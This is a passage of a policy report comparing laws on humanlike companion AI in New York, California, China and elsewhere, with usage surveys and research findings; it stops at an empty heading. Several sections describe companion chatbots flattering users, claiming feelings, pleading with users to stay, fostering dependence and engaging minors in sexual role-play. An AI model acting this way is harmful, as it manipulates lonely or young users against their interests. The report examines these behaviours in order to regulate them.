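# National rules for humanlike companion AI in China, the United States, the European Union and elsewhere

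## What companion AI is and which design behaviors rules can reach

Companion AI is conversational software that simulates a person and keeps up an emotional or social relationship with its user over many sessions. People use it as a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed mainly for this use. Some people also use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, as companions.

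Governments began to write rules for companion AI in 2025, after parents in the United States sued over the suicides of children who had confided in chatbots. New York and California acted early, and more US states followed in 2026. China's national regulation, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, has been in force since July 15, 2026. The European Union relies mainly on a general duty to disclose that a system is an AI. These regimes restrict different product behaviors, protect different groups of users and assign enforcement to different parties. They also often use different words for the same thing, so comparing them requires a common list of behaviors and the legal tools that lawmakers apply to them.

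### How software comes to resemble a person

A companion's replies come from a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a conversation plausibly. By itself, the model has no fixed character and keeps nothing from one session to the next. The operator, the company that makes the service available (the "provider" in Chinese and EU law), adds a character and memory. A persona prompt, a block of instructions the model receives before the user's first message, sets a name, a temperament and a way of speaking. Memory software saves notes on each conversation and inserts them into later prompts, so the character appears to recall the user's life. Speech synthesis gives the replies a voice, with the pace and intonation of a phone call. A timer can also start the model while the user is away, so that it sends a message the user didn't ask for.

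General-purpose assistants increasingly contain the same features as companion AI. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of twelve open-source projects and compares four companion systems with four assistants. Both groups had memory, timers and unprompted messages, which the assistants used to keep track of tasks. The companions more often stored the model's inferences about the user and the relationship, generated notes about what the character had done while the user was away, and gave the relationship as the reason for getting in touch. The study is based on reading the code without running it, and commercial products were not open to inspection, so it shows how developers can build such a character but not how often the large apps do so.

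They also interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified their own companions. These users knew they had set the timer themselves, but still experienced what the model did after waking as the companion's own choice. Ten enthusiasts are a small and unusual sample, but their accounts suggest that a person can understand exactly what the software is and still respond to it as if it were a person. This matters for any law that relies on telling users they are talking to a machine.

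Users can also turn an ordinary chatbot into a companion, with much less effort. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) examines a Reddit forum of more than 75,000 members about romantic AI companions, most of them running on ChatGPT. It draws on about 42,000 posts and comments, a survey of 43 people and 13 interviews. Members write their own instructions to give the chatbot a stable character, and some move the companion to another company's model when an update changes how it behaves. The chatbot already speaks in the first person and simulates inner states, and earlier research suggests that both prompt people to form social bonds. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended.

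### How many people use it

Estimates of AI companion use vary widely, mostly because surveys count different things. The broadest international figures come from a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 33% of them had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% or so all used AI companions, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led them to use it, using it made them lonelier, or something else explained both.

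By 2025, 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. Only about one in three had used one for social interaction or relationships, a category that includes role-play, conversation practice, friendship and romance.

Estimates of how many US adults use AI for companionship depend on what a survey counts. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 4% of adults said they ever use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, the figure for emotional support or advice was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, put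 the share of "AI companion users" at 27% of adult internet users. That survey counted anyone who had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when feeling lonely. They make up about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

In the Elon survey, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, 64% had used Google's Gemini, and 8% had used Character.AI. These figures cover every kind of use, so they don't show which products people used for companionship. But they make it likely that a law limited to dedicated companion apps would miss much of that use.

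### Nine design behaviors

A design behavior is something a product does because of how its makers built it. The table lists the nine that matter most for the laws, with an example of each, most of them invented. The last column shows whether the behavior arises in the text the model generates or depends on the software around the model.

| Design behavior | Example | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
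| Claiming to be human or to feel | A user asks whether anyone is there, and the reply is "Of course, I'm real, and I was lonely today" | Generated text |
| Claiming a relationship | A teenager reads that nobody else understands her this well | Generated text |
| Flattery | OpenAI described its GPT-4o model as "overly flattering or agreeable," as Lee and colleagues recount | Generated text |
| Remembering | On Friday the chatbot brings up a quarrel that the user described on Monday | Surrounding software |
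| Unprompted contact | After a day of silence, the user's phone shows a message from the companion | Both |
| Resisting the user's exit | A user types goodbye and receives a plea to stay | Generated text |
| Unlimited session length | A conversation runs from the evening until dawn without a pause | Surrounding software |
| Sexual or romantic role-play | A character in xAI's Grok app engages in sexually explicit role-play, an example from Knox and colleagues | Generated text |
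| Response to a crisis | A user mentions suicide, and the service either shows a hotline number or carries on with the story | Both |

Users notice some of these behaviors. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 35% of the group said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much, 27% said it sometimes tries to keep them talking, and 6% said it discourages them from talking with other people. These answers are users' impressions, and users may well not notice when flattery is working on them.

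Knox and colleagues collected reports of more serious cases. Replika users described feeling guilty at the thought of deleting or neglecting a companion, and some companions produced messages in which they appeared hurt by abandonment or afraid of it. Meta's internal rules once allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. Knox and colleagues propose several causes as hypotheses for others to test, including commercial incentives and training that rewards engagement. The developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, openly pursued engagement.

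Crisis response is the only behavior on the list that lawmakers want more of. One respondent to the Elon survey described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action." A rule that requires the service to act may protect that person, but it may also remove their reason for confiding in the software.

### The legal tools

Lawmakers have five main tools for regulating these behaviors. The most common is the disclosure duty, which requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI. It appears in nearly every US chatbot bill of 2026, according to *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), an overview by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank that was tracking 98 such bills in 34 states. Some bills require a notice only at the start of a conversation or every three hours, while others require one every hour or half hour. The notice contradicts any claim by the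 chatbot to be human, but the chatbot can still flatter users, remember what they tell it and message them first.

A ban on outputs or features goes further, because it requires the operator to change what the product does. California's SB 1119, a September 2026 law on companion chatbots and children, contains many such bans. For example, an operator that admits children must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest in a child or using excessive praise (statute text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026).

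A protective default is a setting that starts in the safer position and that only certain people may change. Under SB 1119, a child's account starts with memory across conversations and push notifications off, and with limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. The idea has spread quickly since early 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum surveyed the bills and found none that would set session limits.

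The California statute thus treats the two groups of behaviors in the table differently, and there is a technical reason to do so. Feng and colleagues found that whether a limit holds depends on whether code or a prompt enforces it. An operator can disable notifications in code, and none will go out. To limit flattery, it can train the model, instruct it and filter its replies, but some flattering replies will still get through, and people will disagree about which ones count. SB 1119 prohibits praise "disproportionate to the context," a standard that requires a judgment about each conversation. A regulator can check a default by opening a test account, but checking a ban on outputs takes a large sample of conversations and an agreed way to score them.

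Duties of process regulate what the company does, rather than how the product behaves. They include risk assessments before release, independent audits, and filings or reports to an authority. China's Interim Measures require safety assessments, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes, and SB 1119 requires both a risk assessment and audits. Such duties can reach behaviors that no legislator thought to list, but their effect depends heavily on how candidly the company assesses itself and on who reads the result. A crisis protocol is a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. It combines a duty of process with a required output, since the operator has to maintain the procedure and show the user the referral.

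The strictest rules mostly protect minors, and they work only if the operator can tell which users are minors. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age, such as a signal from an app store or an estimate from a face scan. Laws that don't require it often rely on actual knowledge, meaning that the protections apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. That standard spares adults an age check but gives operators little reason to find out who is a minor. SB 1119 abandons it as the trigger for protection. According to Senator Padilla's office (2026), which announced the law on behalf of its sponsor, operators must use an age-bracket signal that a separate California law requires. The statute also lets operators skip the check if they apply the main protections for children to everyone.

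### Scope by purpose and scope by capability

These tools apply only to products that fall within the law's definition. A law can define its scope by purpose, covering products designed or marketed as companions, or by capability, covering any product able to act as one.

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, takes the first approach. It covers chatbots that their developers designed or marketed to simulate interpersonal or emotional relationships, according to *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). California's 2025 law, *SB 243*, takes the second. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs," including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions (LegiScan, 2025). SB 1119 adopts the same definition.

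Rules that define their scope by a chatbot's purpose give developers more certainty and leave tutoring programs and office tools alone. But purpose depends partly on how a company presents its product, which can change quickly. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow mature content for adults who had verified their age, but it had abandoned the planned "adult mode" by March 2026, according to Lee and colleagues. Such a plan could be evidence that a company intends its chatbot for intimate conversation. Dropping the plan removes that evidence, even though people who already treat the chatbot as a partner can continue to do so.

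Defining a law's scope by capability avoids that problem but makes the scope very broad, since almost any fluent chatbot with a memory can meet somebody's social needs. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that such a definition may cover general-purpose assistants, tutoring tools and wellness apps. California therefore exempts bots that are "used only" for customer service, productivity or several other purposes. The law probably still covers ChatGPT, because people use it for much more than work. It is less clear whether it covers a customer service bot that will also chat about a user's bad day.

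New York's 2025 law sits between the two approaches. Gluck and Fryc describe a behavioral test, which a system meets if it retains information from earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue on personal matters. An operator might escape the law by removing one of these features. That would not necessarily be a failure of the law, because the features are part of what worried legislators.

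China's Interim Measures also define their subject by what a service does. Article 2 covers services that offer the public in China continuous emotional interaction simulating a natural person's character, patterns of thought and style of communication, according to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). This wording is narrower than California's test because a service must actually provide continuous interaction, whereas in California the capacity to sustain a relationship is enough.

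## The first US laws: New York and California in 2025

New York enacted a law on companion AI on May 9, 2025, and California followed with SB 243 on October 13. The main requirements of both laws are a notice that the companion isn't human and a crisis protocol. California also added duties toward minors, the first in any companion chatbot law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). California's legislature had also passed AB 1064, a much stricter bill on children's access to companions, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the same day he signed SB 243.

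### New York's Article 47

Article 47 of New York's General Business Law took effect on November 5, 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship," whether romantic or platonic. Its behavioral test lists three features joined by "and" (memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue), so the law covers only products that have all three.

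The exemptions cover customer service, internal business tools and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The text leaves unclear whether this last exemption covers general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is primarily a tool for work and research, even though some people treat it as a partner.

An operator that offers an AI companion in New York must have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts and expressions of self-harm. When the system detects them, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. The law requires "reasonable efforts," so a single missed message is not necessarily a violation. It doesn't specify how accurate detection must be or expressly require the chatbot to end the conversation.

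Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, though it need not give this opening notice more than once a day. In a continuing conversation, the operator must repeat the message at least every three hours. Someone who talks to a companion from six in the evening until one in the morning should therefore get at least three notices, at six, nine and midnight, while someone who opens the app ten times in a day for ten minutes each may get only one.

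Only the attorney general can enforce these duties under Article 47. Violators face a penalty of up to $15,000 per day, which goes to a state suicide prevention fund, according to the full text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul sent AI companies an open letter reminding them of the law when it took effect.

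An earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have gone further. It would have required the notice to state that the companion was a computer program and "unable to feel human emotion." The protocol would also have had to address physical or financial harm to other people, and people harmed by a violation could have sued. The enacted law includes none of these provisions, and it allows a companion that displays the required notice to tell users how much it missed them.

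### California's SB 243, clause by clause

SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to any AI system capable of meeting a user's social needs. This test is broader than New York's because it doesn't require the system to remember past sessions or ask unprompted questions. The law exempts bots used only for business purposes, as well as some video game characters and smart speakers. According to the text on LegiScan, a game character is exempt only if it keeps to the subject of the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and a smart speaker loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship across interactions or generates outputs likely to elicit emotional responses.

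The general disclosure duty applies only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human. An app that openly presents its characters as AI may therefore owe its adult users no notice. The clause also doesn't help users who respond to a companion as a person despite knowing that it is AI, as the women Feng and colleagues interviewed did. When notice is required, the clause sets no time for it and doesn't require the operator to repeat it. Levi, McTigue and Slawe's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests that companies may want to notify everyone, given the risk of lawsuits.

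California, like New York, makes a crisis protocol a condition of operating a companion chatbot. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Unlike New York's, it must also cover the chatbot's replies, with measures to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. The Future of Privacy Forum notes a risk to privacy, since operators may have to analyze conversations and retain sensitive inferences about users' mental health to comply.

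Operators owe three further duties to users they know to be minors:

- They must disclose that the user is interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be misled.
- At least every three hours of continuing interaction, they must by default remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- They must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct."

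The last duty has a large gap, because a written sexual role-play with a 15-year-old contains no visual material and the chatbot can take part without telling the child to do anything. The word "knows" leaves another gap, since SB 243 doesn't require operators to ask users their age. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a 2026 follow-up bill proposed to extend the sexual content rule beyond visual material, drop the phrase "institute reasonable measures," and specify that the duties toward minors depend on actual knowledge.

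From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the preceding calendar year and what protocols they have for handling suicidal ideation. The office will publish data from the reports. The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but doesn't define them. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because a high count could mean that many users are in distress, that detection works well or that the filter flags harmless text such as song lyrics.

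All operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The law creates a private right of action, so a person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

### How the bill changed before it passed

For most of 2025, SB 243 included considerably more protections for adults. The July version, analyzed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), would have required a notice to every user at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that. It would also have required regular independent audits of each platform, with the operator publishing a summary of the findings.

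That version also required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or from encouraging more use. The committee's example was an unsolicited message such as "I miss you." The clause was still in the bill on August 20, when the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) summarized it, but the September 4 text no longer contained it. It was the only part of SB 243 that addressed unprompted contact or attempts to keep users talking.

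The floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) lists other changes in the September text. Legislators limited the recurring notices to known minors, required the general notice only when users would be misled, replaced the audits with self-reporting and exempted video games and smart speakers. The July bill would also have required operators to report how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user. The enacted law doesn't require the second figure, which would have been the most direct public measure of dangerous behavior by the product.

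The final law also added a rule on sexual content for minors and a reminder to take a break, neither of which was in the July version, and it extended the crisis protocol beyond what users expressed. It therefore does more for known minors than the July text in these respects, but adults lost most of what the bill had offered them.

The governor's office had consulted on the latest amendments, according to two people briefed on the matter and cited in Lima-Strong's *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (2025). Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before final passage. The state's pediatricians' association did too, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025). Some industry groups came to favor SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064, but TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI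 and Anthropic, opposed both bills to the end.

### AB 1064 and the veto

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have regulated the product itself. It prohibited operators from making a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviors. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists them:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
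- offering therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or another appropriate adult
- encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or safety
- optimizing engagement at the expense of these safeguards

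The bill took its definition of a companion from New York but narrowed the exemption. New York exempts systems "primarily" designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance, whereas AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) exempts only those "solely" designed and marketed for such purposes. That wording would have given ChatGPT a much weaker claim to the exemption, and the legislature's analysis expressly counted general-purpose chatbots that simulate relationships as companions. AB 1064 also went beyond SB 243 on age, since from 2027 its protections would have applied to every user unless the operator had reasonably determined that the person was not a child.

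Newsom wrote in the veto message that he supported the goal, but that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely and judge its output. He preferred to build on SB 243 and promised to work on a new bill in 2026. He described SB 243 as preventing chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, but the law's text is narrower.

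The case for the veto rests mainly on the words "not foreseeably capable." An operator can make harmful replies rare but can hardly show that they will never occur. The industry coalition gave the example of a chatbot that offers weight-loss tips to a teenager whose eating disorder it has no information about. The coalition also asked how a chatbot that must not put a child's beliefs ahead of the facts should answer a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. A company that takes the standard literally might well exclude minors.

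Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill targeted the most harmful features and "would have still allowed for educational tools for children" (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). The definition gives her some support, because a tutoring program that never asks unprompted questions about feelings would not be a companion, and its developer would not have to prove anything about its replies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) disputed this in its veto request, arguing that almost any chatbot remembers context and discusses personal matters, and that even checking whether a user needs anything could count as an emotion-based question.

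That last reading is strained, because the system must also simulate a sustained humanlike relationship. But the bill didn't define "emotion-based," and a company facing private lawsuits would have reason to be cautious. The veto request is less persuasive on cost. Its upper estimate of $40 billion a year in lost tax revenue assumes that California misses out on most of AI's economic benefits, a loss that is hard to attribute to a bill about companion AI for children.

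Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign for the veto. Lima-Strong notes that the governor's reasoning echoed the industry's arguments. The drafting problem was still real, but a narrower standard, such as a duty to take reasonable measures against the same behaviors, would have avoided much of it.

### What an adult user gains

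For an adult who uses a companion app, the two enacted laws compare as follows.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is not human | At the start, at most once a day, and at least every three hours | Only if a reasonable person would be misled, with no schedule |
| Crisis response | Detection and referral | Referral, plus a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content |
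| Public information | None required | Protocol details online, and annual data from 2027 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 per day | Injured person, at least $1,000 per violation |
| Limits on flattery, memory, unprompted messages or pleas to stay | None | None |

New York's adult users are better informed than California's but have a weaker remedy. If a user is harmed because an app has no crisis protocol, in California that person can sue for the full loss and recover legal fees. In New York they can complain to the attorney general, who may or may not act, and any penalty goes to the state fund. The California remedy is less useful for a missing notice, because an adult would have to show that the chatbot was likely to mislead a reasonable person and that the missing notice caused an injury.

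Neither law gives adults much protection against the features that make a companion absorbing. An operator can comply with both and still sell a character that praises everything the user does, remembers everything they confide and sends a sad message if they don't write for a day.

### The dispute over scope

TechNet and its allies objected that SB 243 covers general-purpose models, which they considered much less likely to be mistaken for a person. They asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview meets a "social need," and whether one that draws on earlier queries sustains a "relationship." The Assembly privacy committee answered that social needs concern belonging, as in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and that a mock interview would not typically be a core social relationship. It defended covering general-purpose chatbots by citing people who had become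 attached to them, including a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT.

The committee wrote that a chatbot falls within the law if someone designs it or uses it in a way that begins to fulfill emotional needs. This is a good explanation of why ChatGPT should be covered, but it is less helpful to a company deciding whether its own product is, because a developer cannot know in advance how every customer will use a product. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gives the example of a hotel's virtual concierge so likable that guests want to keep talking to it. It is unclear whether the exemption for bots used "only" for customer service would apply.

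The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) reproduces a constitutional objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The group argued that the bill's crisis protocol and its limits on rewards and engagement regulate speech based on its content. Such rules face strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. The group accepted that preventing suicide is probably a compelling interest, but considered the protocol requirement too vague because it described the protocol as "including, but not limited to" a referral. The legislature removed the engagement limits and kept that phrase. The committee's analysis noted that courts generally apply a more lenient test to required commercial disclosures, which makes the bill's notices easier to defend than its protocol.

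TechNet also warned that private lawsuits would punish companies for trivial errors, such as a glitch that delays a three-hour notice. The final law reduces this risk because it allows only injured people to sue and requires companies to give recurring notices only to users they know are minors.

### The charge of weak protection

Advocates for children had the opposite complaint. In *SB 243 Remove Support*, Haworth (2025) withdrew Tech Oversight California's backing on September 7, warning that the amended bill would give families "a false sense of protection." Haworth objected to the reduced notices, the weak rules on sexual content, the knowledge standard, the new exemptions, the loss of audits and the delay in reporting until 2027. The enacted text supports most of these objections. However, the exemptions are narrower than the letter suggests, because they don't cover a game character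 that chats freely about a child's troubles.

Senator Josh Becker, a co-author of the bill, defended the narrower version in TechCrunch's *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots*, saying it addressed the harms without requiring anything technically impossible or "just a lot of paperwork for nothing." That defense applies better to the deleted independent audit than to the deleted requirement to show adults a notice every three hours, which is easy to meet and which New York already imposed. An audit costs more, but without one the state depends on operators' own accounts of whether their protocols work.

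In his office's release *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's main author, called its safeguards a "bedrock for further regulation." In the same release Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after forming a relationship with a chatbot, welcomed the law and said a companion would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide. The statute requires a protocol but doesn't guarantee that result. Padilla followed in 2026 with SB 1119, which replaces SB 243's provisions on minors. New York addressed companion features for minors in a separate Article 48.

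## China's rules, from the December 2025 draft to the April 2026 text

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the Interim Measures on December 27, 2025, two and a half months after California enacted SB 243. It took comments until January 25 and issued the final version on April 10, 2026. Four more agencies, responsible for economic planning, industry, policing and market regulation, also signed the final version. Both versions prohibit encouraging users of any age to become emotionally dependent on a companion, a practice the first US laws did not restrict.

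### Why five agencies acted

China has limited minors' time on video games for years, and its 2023 regulation on generative AI already called for measures against addiction. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes that call as vague and notes that no enforcement followed. Chinese policy circles then paid close attention to the US lawsuit against Character.AI over the death of a Florida teenager. In September 2025, an influential Chinese framework on AI safety listed dependence on humanlike AI among the technology's risks.

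In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an AI chat app, over suggestive content that harmed minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) cites media reports that this app or a similar one had induced a 10-year-old girl to cut her wrist.

Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI. The figure doesn't show whether AI made these children withdraw or whether they were already withdrawn when they turned to it.

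The government nevertheless wants the industry to grow. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in an official commentary on the draft that national policy calls for faster development of companion AI. Li also saw risks in irrational dependence, the handling of intimate data, and poor age checks and content filters. Article 6 of the final text encourages operators to expand into childcare, companionship for older people and support for people with special needs.

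### The older rules underneath

China has no general AI law, as Jia and Long (2026) of the law firm Han Kun point out in a commentary on the draft, so regulators have to rely on other statutes. Article 1 of the Measures cites the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and a regulation that protects minors online. As a departmental regulation, the Measures rank below these laws.

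They also add to three earlier regulations on AI, which Latham & Watkins summarize and which companion operators must still follow:

- The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require operators to file certain algorithms with the regulator. They must also let users turn off personalized recommendations, according to Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), also of Han Kun.
- The rules on "deep synthesis," in force since January 2023, require labels on synthetic content and checks of users' real identity.
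- The generative AI measures of August 2023 cover training data, content moderation and complaints.

These rules deal mostly with data, algorithms and individual pieces of content. Chen Zihan (2026), writing in the newspaper *Legal Daily*, argues that they miss harm that builds up over time, because every message can comply even when the conversation as a whole is emotionally manipulative. A filter that checks one reply at a time may pass "I understand you better than they do," even if the companion repeats it to a lonely user every evening for a year. By this argument, the rules have to cover the product's design and the company's goals for it.

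A separate regulation from 2026 requires ethics reviews for some AI projects. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, expect that many humanlike products will need an additional review by outside experts, because the regulation covers systems with a strong effect on users' emotions. An operator can skip the outside review if an existing filing or approval made ethics a condition.

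### Which services the final text covers

Article 2 applies to "continuous" emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, but only if they involve no such interaction. Duan and colleagues treat continuity as the decisive test, under which the Measures cover long-term companionship but not a single exchange with a customer service bot. A product labeled a study assistant is therefore not excluded if it also comforts the same student every night.

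The Measures apply only to services available to the public within China. Latham & Watkins thinks they probably don't reach operators based abroad, because the text doesn't mention such operators, while the generative AI regulation does. Jia and Long read similar wording in the draft as covering services that foreign companies offer to people in China.

### Flattery, dependence and manipulation

Article 8 lists what operators may not do. One ban covers excessive catering to users, emotional dependence and damage to users' real relationships. Operators also may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Duan and colleagues give spending and investment as examples.

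Translations differ on what a regulator must show to prove excessive catering. The English version in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) joins the elements with "or," so flattery alone could be a violation. In City-Yuwa's Japanese version, the flattery must induce dependence and harm the user's relationships. The Chinese wording has no "or" before the harm to relationships and fits the Japanese version better. If that reading is right, an operator could argue that it did not break the rule by flattering a user who had no close relationships to harm.

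Under Article 10, an operator may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. A company can hide a goal more easily than a feature, so a regulator would probably need internal documents, such as targets for time spent in the app, to prove a violation. The article also requires operators to be able to warn of excessive dependence, guide users on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health.

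The Measures don't specifically restrict memory or unprompted messages for adults. A companion may remember a quarrel and ask about it the next morning, unless doing so is part of inducing dependence or manipulating the user.

### Notices, breaks and leaving

Article 18 contains three notices, each with its own trigger:

- The operator must tell all users that they are interacting with AI and not with a human.
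- When it finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind the user prominently, for example in a pop-up, that AI generates the content.
- After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind any user to watch the time, either in the conversation or in a pop-up.

Some English summaries merge these notices. Sixth Tone describes a reminder every two hours for users the platform believes are dependent, and Latham & Watkins list the two-hour reminder among the steps for users who show signs of dependence. Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone*, which covers the draft, describes the AI notice itself as repeating every two hours. Xinhua correctly lists the reminders separately.

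An adult who chats from eight to eleven in the evening should get the time reminder, and the operator can send it without judging the user's state of mind. Someone who opens the app forty times a day for five minutes each time will never trigger the timer, but the pattern may be a sign of dependence that requires the pop-up. Neither reminder forces anyone to stop, and whether such reminders shorten use is an empirical question.

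Article 19 requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, whether through the window's controls, by voice or with a keyword. The service may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. Neither of the US laws from 2025 contains such a rule. Article 19 is clearest for explicit commands. If a user writes "I should really go to bed," the operator has to decide whether that was a request to leave.

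### Crisis duties

Under Article 12, operators must require users to register and provide necessary information, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Under Article 13, if a user shows extreme emotions, the service must generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly faces a threat to life or health, such as self-harm or suicide, the operator must step in to help and promptly notify the contact. The same duty applies when a user is suffering or about to suffer a major financial loss, which could cover an older person being scammed.

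New York and California require a referral to a crisis service but leave it to the user to call. The Chinese rule can bring help to someone who would never call a hotline. It may also reveal what a user said in confidence to the relative they were trying to avoid, and the article has no exception for this. It requires operators to protect privacy while they identify risks but doesn't explain how to do both. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a journal interview republished by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the center's deputy secretary-general, Xin Yanyan, says the balance between users' autonomy and necessary protection will have to be worked out continually in practice.

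### Minors and older users

Article 14 bars operators from offering minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships, even with a parent's consent. Operators need consent from a parent or guardian to offer other humanlike services to children under 14. A 16-year-old can therefore talk to a simulated history teacher without parental consent. The article leaves unclear whether a virtual best friend counts as an intimate relationship.

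Operators must also provide a minor mode with regular reminders of reality and optional time limits. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. Operators have to take effective measures to identify minors, whereas SB 243 lets them wait until they learn a user's age. They must then switch minors to this mode or take other measures under national rules. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that minors can still register with an adult's ID or phone number.

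For older users, Article 15 requires guidance on healthy use, prominent warnings about risks, and prompt answers to requests for help. It doesn't restrict the kinds of characters they may talk to.

### Assessments, app stores and fines

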